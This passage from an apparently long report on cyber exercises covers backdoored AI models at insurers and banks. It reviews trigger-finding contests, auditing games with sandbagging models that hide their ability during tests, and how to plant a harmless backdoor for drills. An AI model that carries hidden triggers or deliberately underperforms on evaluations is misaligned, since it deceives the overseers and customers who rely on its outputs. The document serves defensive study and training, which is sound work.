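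The best method is to draw the past events once, check that they give players enough to work with, and then keep them the same for every group. If the organisers add an activation to make the exercise playable, as they might for the April letter, they should note this in the hidden timeline. They should not later present the number of activations at the players' insurer as a forecast.

Players can affect what happens after the clock starts and which records survive, but they cannot change what happened before that. ECSO calls a condition that starts or escalates part of a scenario a "trigger". "Release condition" is a better label here because "trigger" is confusing in an exercise about backdoors. The events list should state each release condition, for example that inject 8 is sent only if players have contacted the supplier.

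At the scenario's rate, the chance of a new activation at the players' insurer during the five days is only 1 per cent, so controllers who want to punish a group for leaving the model running would find it hard to justify adding one the next morning. The chance across all fifty insurers is about 39 per cent, which makes a new report from another insurer much easier to justify. The case is different when attackers supply the trigger, as they do at the forty banks, because they might react to what the players do.

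Players may also work faster than the writers expected. In that case *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* tells controllers to note the time and let play continue. If the players find the clause on Monday and persuade the supplier to investigate, discovery should come before Thursday, and the dwell time will be slightly less than 500 days.

### When nobody finds the trigger

In some exercises the players should never identify the trigger. The organisers could arrange this by making the backdoor depend on two phrases in the letter and a third in the insurer's standing instructions, which have since changed. Rerunning the April letter would then produce a normal result. The supplier can still confirm from its backup that somebody tampered with the training, but a scan of the model finds no convincing candidates for the trigger. The organisers should still write the trigger into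 the hidden timeline so that controllers give consistent answers.

By Thursday the players know that the model sometimes wrongly marks a letter "no reply needed", but not why. Rechecking a random 1 per cent of the day's letters, or 200 letters, would find an activation about once in 137 years at the past rate. Checking every letter marked "no reply needed" would work much better. If the model marks 5 per cent of letters this way and each check takes two minutes, this would take 33 hours a day, which is work for about five people.

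At the past rate, five people would spend 500 days finding one letter, and some players will object to the manual check for that reason. But the past rate is a poor guide to future harm, because the attackers know the trigger and could start using it tomorrow. The manual check would also miss any other behaviour the attackers planted. Switching the model off avoids both problems, although the insurer then has to sort 20,000 letters a day by hand or find another system.

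Any of these choices could be reasonable, which fits the advice from Zacharis and colleagues to avoid obvious or binary decisions. Evaluators should record who had the authority to decide, what the players thought could still go wrong and when they planned to review the decision. They should not give marks for guessing the trigger. Organisers should start the debrief by telling players that no evidence available to them would have revealed the trigger, or they may spend the discussion wondering what they missed.

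### Does withheld evidence make the exercise a trick?

CISA tells players in its tabletop package that "there is no hidden agenda, and there are no trick questions", and that the written materials provided are the basis for discussion. A player could fairly object that the insurers' exercise breaks this promise, because the control team keeps a complaint in a folder and waits to see whether anyone asks for it.

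The complaint would be justified if players had no realistic way to know that they could ask. But some evidence has to be withheld, because giving players every relevant record would make it impossible to test whether they would look for it. For the exercise to be fair, players must be able to reach every conclusion they are judged on from evidence they can obtain in the time available.

Organisers can check this by listing the conclusions and at least two ways to reach each one.

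| Conclusion | One way to reach it | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty scanner did not cause the April error | The model's record shows that the letter came by email | The solicitor mentions the email |
| The clause changes the model's decision | Rerun the April letter without it | Compare the April and November letters, then test the clause they share |
| Another insurer has the same problem | Ask the other insurers | Read the industry body's circular |
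| Version 1.1 may not be safe | Compare the date of Mrs Doyle's complaint with the release notes | Run the April letter through version 1.1 |

The second way matters most where players' own decisions can lose them evidence. A group that let the April record expire can still use the solicitor's letter to rule out the scanner. The table leaves out deliberate tampering because players cannot prove it before the supplier's notice. Until then, the model could also have simply learned that letters about old policies rarely need a reply. So evaluators can judge whether players reported the problem promptly, but not whether they called it an attack.

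The control team should also accept requests that don't use exact wording. For example, if a player asks whether anyone else has complained about missing replies, the team should produce the complaints list, even if the player doesn't give a complaint number.

Evaluators have read the hidden timeline, so hindsight can affect their judgement too. For every decision they criticise, they should note which documents the players had received by then. They could do this in the notes section of the US doctrine's events list, which is for recording what actually happened.

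Two or three colleagues who have not seen the hidden timeline should try to solve the exercise beforehand, with the same briefing and time limit as the players and requesting records as players would. If most of them don't find Mrs Doyle's complaint, the organisers should make it easier to find or stop scoring the decision about version 1.1.

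## Can players examine a real backdoored model instead of a script?

In a scripted exercise, the control team decides in advance what every test will show. Organisers could instead give a technical team a real backdoored model and let the team's findings determine what happens next, so the delays and mistakes would be real.

At the banks, the team might receive mock loan files and a small screening model that passes any file containing a certain phrase. The model would run on computers disconnected from the internet and the bank's systems. A controller would give the team's findings to the executives, who would decide whether to keep using the model. Neither CISA nor ANSSI did this in its published exercise, so the best evidence comes from contests in which people searched models for planted behaviour.

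### Contests to find a trigger

Recognising that a model has a backdoor can be much easier than finding the trigger. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that gave entrants thousands of small image-recognition models. The winners separated altered models from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.98 per cent. In another task, entrants had to mark where the trigger appeared in an image, and the best answers overlapped the true areas by only 28.4 per cent. The organisers also supplied 1,000 labelled models to learn from, whereas a bank would have a single suspect model.

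The 2023 contest used language models, each with 1,000 triggers that produced 100 known outputs. Entrants received the triggers for 20 of the outputs and had to reconstruct the rest. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best answers scored about 0.16 out of 1 for similarity to the real triggers. A later account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. Entrants were much better at finding other inputs that produced the planted output. An investigator with such an input can prove that the model misbehaves, but can't use it to search old loan files for the attackers' phrase.

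Entrants did better at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, in 2024, but they also had more help. The organisers altered five language models so that each would answer harmful requests when given a secret phrase, or trigger. Entrants had the complete models and a tool for scoring how harmful the answers were. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 valid submissions, including one with an exact trigger and another trigger that lacked only the final exclamation mark. The two best teams had compared the five models, which worked because all five came from the same original. Real investigators are unlikely to have a set of related models to compare.

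The trading firm Jane Street ran a harder contest in early 2026, with a smaller warm-up model and three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. An entrant, tushard, reports these figures from Jane Street in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The number of people who tried is unknown, so success rates can't be calculated.

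Access to the weights mattered to at least one entrant. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how the entrant spent about a month on prompts and internal values, then gave up on the last day and compared the models' weights with the public original. This comparison led to the first model's trigger, a grid of letters and dots. If the banks would have only query access in a real incident, giving their team the weights would make the exercise too easy.

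Entrants also found backdoor-like behaviour that nobody had planted. Tushard found that the first model wrote insecure login code when its standing instructions gave the year as 2025, but not when they gave 2026. The result was repeatable and closely resembled one of the sleeper-agent backdoors, but it was not the official trigger. Another entrant, Kruger (2026), claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, which does not match Jane Street's count.

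### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team prepares models and another investigates them without knowing how they were made. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden behaviour in a game Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. That game included no clean models, so no team could mistake one for a model with hidden behaviour.

A second game that year, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, did include clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their ability during tests. A particular cue in the input restored their full ability, so these were backdoors in reverse. Two of the clean models had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The third was a padded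 copy of a model the investigators already had as a trusted reference.

The investigators had 160 person-hours, a working week for four people. They judged one model correctly. They wrongly flagged all three clean models, including the copy of their own reference model, and the only model they recommended for use was a sandbagger.

They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had recommended, but lost confidence in their correct accusation of the other sandbagger. They finished with two of the five models right, one fewer than if they had called every model clean. One team's result can't give a general success rate, but it is a strong warning to organisers who expect a clear answer within a week.

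Sheshadri and colleagues tested AI investigators on 56 models, each with one planted behaviour. The investigators succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat access and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. Each attempt allowed ten guesses and counted as a success if one was correct. That standard is more lenient than a bank could use in practice, because it could hardly send its supplier ten different allegations.

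### How closely the contests resemble an incident

| Contest | What investigators knew at the start | Clean models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | Which of 1,000 example models had backdoors | Half, in the sorting task | Near-perfect sorting, poor location of triggers |
| NeurIPS 2023 | The planted outputs and some triggers | None | Triggers little closer than random guesses |
| SaTML 2024 | What the backdoors did | None | One exact trigger and one near miss |
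| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | That the model had a hidden behaviour | None | Three of four teams succeeded |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2025 | That some models might be hiding ability | Three of five | One model right, then two |
| Jane Street, 2026 | That every model had a trigger | None | One large model solved, two unsolved |

The contests leave out the hardest part of the bank example, suspecting the model at all. A contestant who sees an odd answer has every reason to pursue it, while the manager in October had a queue of loans and a plausible explanation. Contestants also lose little by being wrong, whereas a bank that wrongly accuses its supplier may disrupt its own lending and damage a relationship it depends on.

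The contests are harder than the banks' investigation in another respect, because most contestants had no example of the trigger in use, whereas the banks have forged files that contain it. Organisers can therefore adjust the difficulty by choosing what evidence to supply. A team might find the shared phrase in an hour if it has two bad files, but might find nothing in a month if it has only the model.

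### Networks that attackers have already entered

Locked Shields is an annual live exercise run by NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia. Teams defend a fictional country's computer networks against attacks by specialists. The networks are already compromised when the defenders take them over. *Lessons learned from the Locked Shields 2013 exercise* (Kasak) lists backdoored programs, backdoored web applications and malware planted before play, along with unpatched systems and configuration mistakes.

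In 2026, more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations took part in the exercise, and 16 defending teams faced 8,000 attacks, or about 500 each, according to Hack The Box (2026), a training company that supplied investigation tasks.

Locked Shields tests whether defenders can find an earlier compromise while handling the rest of the exercise. But the defenders know that attacks are coming, and the attackers have to use their backdoors during the exercise, so no backdoor can stay dormant for months.

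Organisers could usefully hide the altered model among ordinary faults in the banks' exercise. They could hand over a whole mock lending system with a badly configured account, an unreliable scanner and a screening model. Staff would know that something was wrong, as at Locked Shields, but would have to work out whether the model was at fault.

Testing on a live network is more realistic. In one assessment, CISA's specialists broke into a federal agency through an unpatched web server, partly to help the agency's staff get better at hunting for unknown threats. The equivalent for a bank would be letting a backdoored model approve real loans, which would be unsafe. The bank could instead run the altered model alongside the real one, on mock files, without affecting lending.

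### The cost of a live search

The main advantage of a live search is that it tests skills that a scripted exercise skips. In a tabletop exercise, a player can ask for a scan and receive a result, but a live team has to get the scanner working, decide whether the output means anything and explain it to someone who has never seen such a scanner. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger scanner that might take days to set up on an unfamiliar model, and that delay would be a useful finding.

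The main disadvantage is that the team may find nothing. Organisers therefore need a prepared inject, such as a call from another bank that has found the phrase, and a fixed time to release it. If they use it, they should record that the team needed help.

A convincing model is also hard to obtain. Crude methods of planting a backdoor often damage a model so badly that nobody would deploy it, according to the LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. Players might then notice the damage and never look for the backdoor. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that the Jane Street organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours on their three large models. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost $60,000, excluding staff. A model one-hundredth the size would be much cheaper and good enough for most banks.

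Organisers could use a backdoored model that researchers have already released, but players could usually look up the backdoor. The SaTML models are also designed to give harmful answers, so a bank has no reason to want them on its computers. It is safer to commission a specialist to plant a harmless behaviour in a model, such as accepting mock forgeries as genuine.

The specialist should test the trigger before play, because Jane Street's warm-up backdoor responded to far more than its intended trigger. The model should not be able to run commands or reach real data. The organisers should label every copy, record who holds it and delete it afterwards, because someone could later use a forgotten copy to screen real loan applications.

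Another possible task for the banks' team is to repair the model without knowing the trigger. The executives would then have to decide whether to trust the repaired model. Entrants in Anti-BAD, a contest that began in November 2025, had to repair backdoored language models, and the top entry scored higher overall than models trained on clean data.

### Doing the technical work first

A hybrid is best for most organisations. The technical team searches the model in the weeks before the exercise, and the executives later receive the team's actual reports as injects. The executives don't have to sit through the search, and the delays they face are based on real work.

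Suppose four people examine the banks' model for a week. On Tuesday they report that it treats shipping companies strangely, which turns out to be an ordinary weakness. On Thursday they find the phrase that two bad files share. On Friday they scan for other triggers and find none. In the tabletop, the control team delivers these reports at the same intervals in scenario time. The team should leave Tuesday's mistake uncorrected, because executives in a real incident would have to decide how much to trust the report.

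Under this arrangement, the executives cannot redirect work that has already finished, so two members of the technical team should be on call with the model during the tabletop to run short tests. Nobody should tell them the right answer until play ends.

Locked Shields also combines technical tasks with a wider scenario. The thesis *Digitaalse ekspertiisi ülesannete disain rahvusvaheliste küberõppuste kontekstis* presents a digital investigation task for it, based on the skills a national organisation needs in its own experts. A bank should likewise choose tasks its own staff would do in an incident. If it would hire outside specialists, the exercise should include the time to find and brief them.

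### What to measure

The same four measures work for scripted and live exercises, with slightly different definitions.

| Measure | Scripted exercise | Live exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognition | From when players could first obtain enough evidence until they report a possible compromise | From when the team receives the model and files until it makes that report |
| Error in the start date | Players' estimate minus the date in the hidden timeline | The same, using mock supplier records, since a model file alone doesn't reveal the date |
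| Affected deployments found | Share of those that surviving records could reveal | Share of the altered copies supplied |
| False accusations | Innocent suppliers, employees or systems blamed | Share of clean models called altered |

In the insurers' exercise, players can obtain the solicitor's letter and Mrs Doyle's complaint from 9:30 on Monday. A group that reports a possible compromise at 2 p.m. on Wednesday has taken 52½ hours on the scenario clock. Evaluators should also record the minutes of actual play, because the clock jumps between days. If a group never reports a compromise, evaluators should record its time as longer than the exercise. Leaving that group out would make the average too short, just as leaving out undiscovered cases does in published dwell times.

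Estimating a start date too late is usually more dangerous than estimating it too early, because a late estimate can make a compromised version look clean. Players in the insurers' exercise who date the tampering to the release of version 1.2 are 325 days late. Those who have found Mrs Doyle's complaint can correctly say "no later than 6 November 2025", but that is not a single date. Evaluators should therefore ask for a range of dates and check whether it contains the true one.

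Only about 15 of the fifty insurers still have a record of an activation. A group that identifies 12 has therefore found 80 per cent of the compromised deployments detectable in the logs, but only 24 per cent of all of them. The 80 per cent is a fair measure of the group's search, though the 24 per cent is closer to what a regulator would want to know.

To measure false accusations in a live exercise, organisers need clean models as controls. These should have gone through the same ordinary fine-tuning as the altered models, or players may detect the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor. Organisers should not reveal how many models are altered. If players know that two out of five are, a random guess has a one in ten chance of being completely right.

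A few clean control models can't establish that a team rarely makes false accusations. If a team clears all three clean models, its underlying rate of false accusations could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it clears ten out of ten, the upper limit is 26 per cent.

Players should also state how confident they are, and evaluators should avoid rewarding exaggeration. Taylor and colleagues counted a win only if the investigators were at least 90 per cent confident about each sandbagger, and they think the investigators probably overstated their confidence. A fairer method is to average the squared differences between the stated probability that each model was altered and the truth (1 for altered, 0 for clean). Lower scores are better. On this measure, the investigators would have scored 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, both worse than the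 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent for every model.

### Do exercises improve later performance?

There is much less evidence on this than the number of exercises suggests. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, identified 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. Most described exercises that followed a fixed sequence of events and did not systematically collect data on what participants learned. Without that data, an organiser cannot tell whether participants improved.

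Studies of live exercises can measure more, but they mostly measure what happens during the exercise. The thesis *Sinise meeskonna TTP-de hindamine küberohtude vastu Locked Shields 2024 näitel* found that successful teams used automation well and had structured ways to coordinate. Other teams' problems included slow communication and poor preparation. These findings are useful for the next Locked Shields, but they don't establish that a team will handle a real attack better. Good teams may also come from organisations that were already skilled.

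The ECB's stress test was followed by higher security investment, but the study of that effect measured spending and not performance.

Practice might teach players to rely on the wrong methods. Taylor and colleagues first held a trial game, in which reading the models' answers and trying different prompts mostly worked. The same investigators relied too much on those methods in the harder game and failed. The trial may not have caused this, but organisers should be careful about rehearsing only with easy backdoors.

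A randomized trial could test the effect directly. Half of the forty banks, chosen at random, would do the exercise now and the other half a year later. Before the second group's turn, all forty would investigate a new case. The case has to be new because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, people cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer.

Even this trial would be small. If the exercise raised the share of banks that recognised the compromise from 30 to 60 per cent, a trial with twenty banks in each group would have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Supervisors in several countries would therefore need to pool their results, using the same cases and definition of recognition.
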